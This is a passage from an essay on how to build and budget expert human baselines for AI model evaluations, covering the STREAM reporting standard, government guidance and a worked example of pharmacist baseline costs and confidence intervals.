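Even the standard's example answer has weaknesses. It describes 15 invented experts who have eight hours, earn $200 an hour and get bonuses of $50, $100 or $200 for scoring above 60%, 70% or 80%. The time limit comes from a pilot with three other experts, which is good practice. But someone who expects to score about 65% gains nothing from reaching 69%, so a bonus for each correct answer would be better. The example also includes a post-test survey in which 14 of the 15 experts rated their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. Bates's trials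 suggest that such ratings partly reflect how well people think they did.

When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found seven criteria that none of the reports met even partially. All three reports came out before the standard. At least one report partly or fully met each of the other 16 criteria assessed, so developers could improve a good deal by copying one another's reporting practices.

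### Government guidance

Recent government guidance on AI evaluation adds little on expert baselines. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments. The draft is for technical staff who run automated tests, and NIST expects to write about other kinds of evaluation later.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to define their purpose before choosing a test, and recommends human baselines for comparing AI with the alternatives. It adds that these baselines "should themselves be statistically robust" but doesn't explain how to make them so. Expert assessments of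 whether AI can do professional work are outside its scope.

The FDA's older radiology guidance is more useful in practice. In it, the agency recommends confidence intervals that account for variation in readers, cases and the reference answers, and prefers that every arm of a study use the same cases. The guidance isn't binding, and because it mainly concerns doctors working with and without software, evaluators would have to adapt it to compare doctors with a model.

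### A 100-question test on a $50,000 budget

Suppose a hospital group has 100 four-option questions about drug interactions and wants to know whether a model answers them better than a typical hospital pharmacist. Published measurements can settle 60 of the questions, and the other 40 need expert judgement. Pharmacists earn $120 an hour, take ten minutes per question on average and get $10 for each correct answer. They answer 60% of the questions correctly. The values of a, b and c are the same as before.

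The ideal plan has 40 pharmacists who each answer all 100 questions. It costs $130,000, and the group has $50,000.

| Cost | 40 people, 100 questions each | 36 people, 25 questions each | 16 people, 25 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with five people | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Screening and paid practice | $4,800 | $4,320 | $1,920 |
| Answering time | $80,000 | $18,000 | $8,000 |
| Bonuses | $24,000 | $5,400 | $2,400 |
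| Writing the key | $7,200 | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| Judging disputes and challenges | $3,600 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Software and staff | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $130,000 | $48,920 | $33,520 |
| 95% interval for the gap | ±10.0 | ±10.4 | ±12.1 |

The group should first stop requiring every pharmacist to answer every question. Having 36 pharmacists each answer 25 randomly assigned questions, with nine answers to every question, saves about $81,000 and widens the interval by less than half a point. Collecting the same 900 answers from nine pharmacists who each took the whole test would give an interval of ±13.4 points.

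This saving makes individual scores less precise. On 25 questions, luck alone gives each pharmacist's score a standard deviation of about nine points, so the group can't reliably report an 80th percentile or name the best pharmacist. It can still report the mean, which it needs for its claim, and compare a nine-person vote with a vote among nine runs of the model.

If the budget fell to $35,000, the group would next cut the number of pharmacists to 16. The result would still be usable, though only a lead of more than 12 points would rule out a tie. With less money than that, the group could drop the 40 questions that need expert judgement and make a narrower claim. With 16 pharmacists answering 15 questions each, the study would cost about $26,000 and the interval would be about ±14 points.

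If the budget has to be cut, the pilot, the answer key and the bonuses should be cut last. The money for bonuses in the $50,000 plan could instead pay for eight more pharmacists, which would narrow the interval by about 0.3 points. But the experiments on pay suggest that weak incentives could lower scores by around four points on a test like this. That bias would be worse than a slightly wider interval, because readers couldn't see it in the results and allow for it.

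### Objections

The most common objection is cost, and it is a serious objection for long tasks. The 24 human attempts in *TasteVal* cost almost $220,000. Few academic groups could pay that, and requiring such a baseline for every benchmark would mainly reduce the number of benchmarks.

Many evaluations don't need an expert baseline. A developer that wants to know whether its new model is better than its old one can compare the two directly. A baseline is worth paying for when someone will rely on the comparison with experts, for example to replace staff or relax a safeguard. If evaluators publish anonymous answer sheets along with the scores, others can calculate whichever statistic they need and compare later models without recruiting more experts.

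Baselines also become outdated as questions leak onto the internet, new research changes the right answers, and experts adopt new tools. But models change much faster than people, so a year-old human score is usually more useful than a year-old model score. Keeping the questions private slows leaks, and the FDA suggests logging everyone who gets access to the test data.

The hospital group could also test eight new pharmacists each year, on 25 questions apiece, for about $6,200. This would detect only changes of about 13 points or more, but a new generation of tools might well cause a change that large.

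The strongest objection, that expert baselines matter less once models outscore most experts, is partly right. If a model leads by 30 points, a 10-point error in the human score doesn't change who is ahead. Another baseline on the same test would then waste money better spent on harder tasks, on panels of specialists or on work with real outcomes.

But the objection assumes that the first baseline was sound. STREAM lets developers skip a human comparison when weaker models are already well above expert level, so a single hurried baseline could keep anyone in a field from running a better one. Before they stop comparing models with experts, evaluators should have at least one baseline whose pay, time limit and answer key they would defend if the experts had won.
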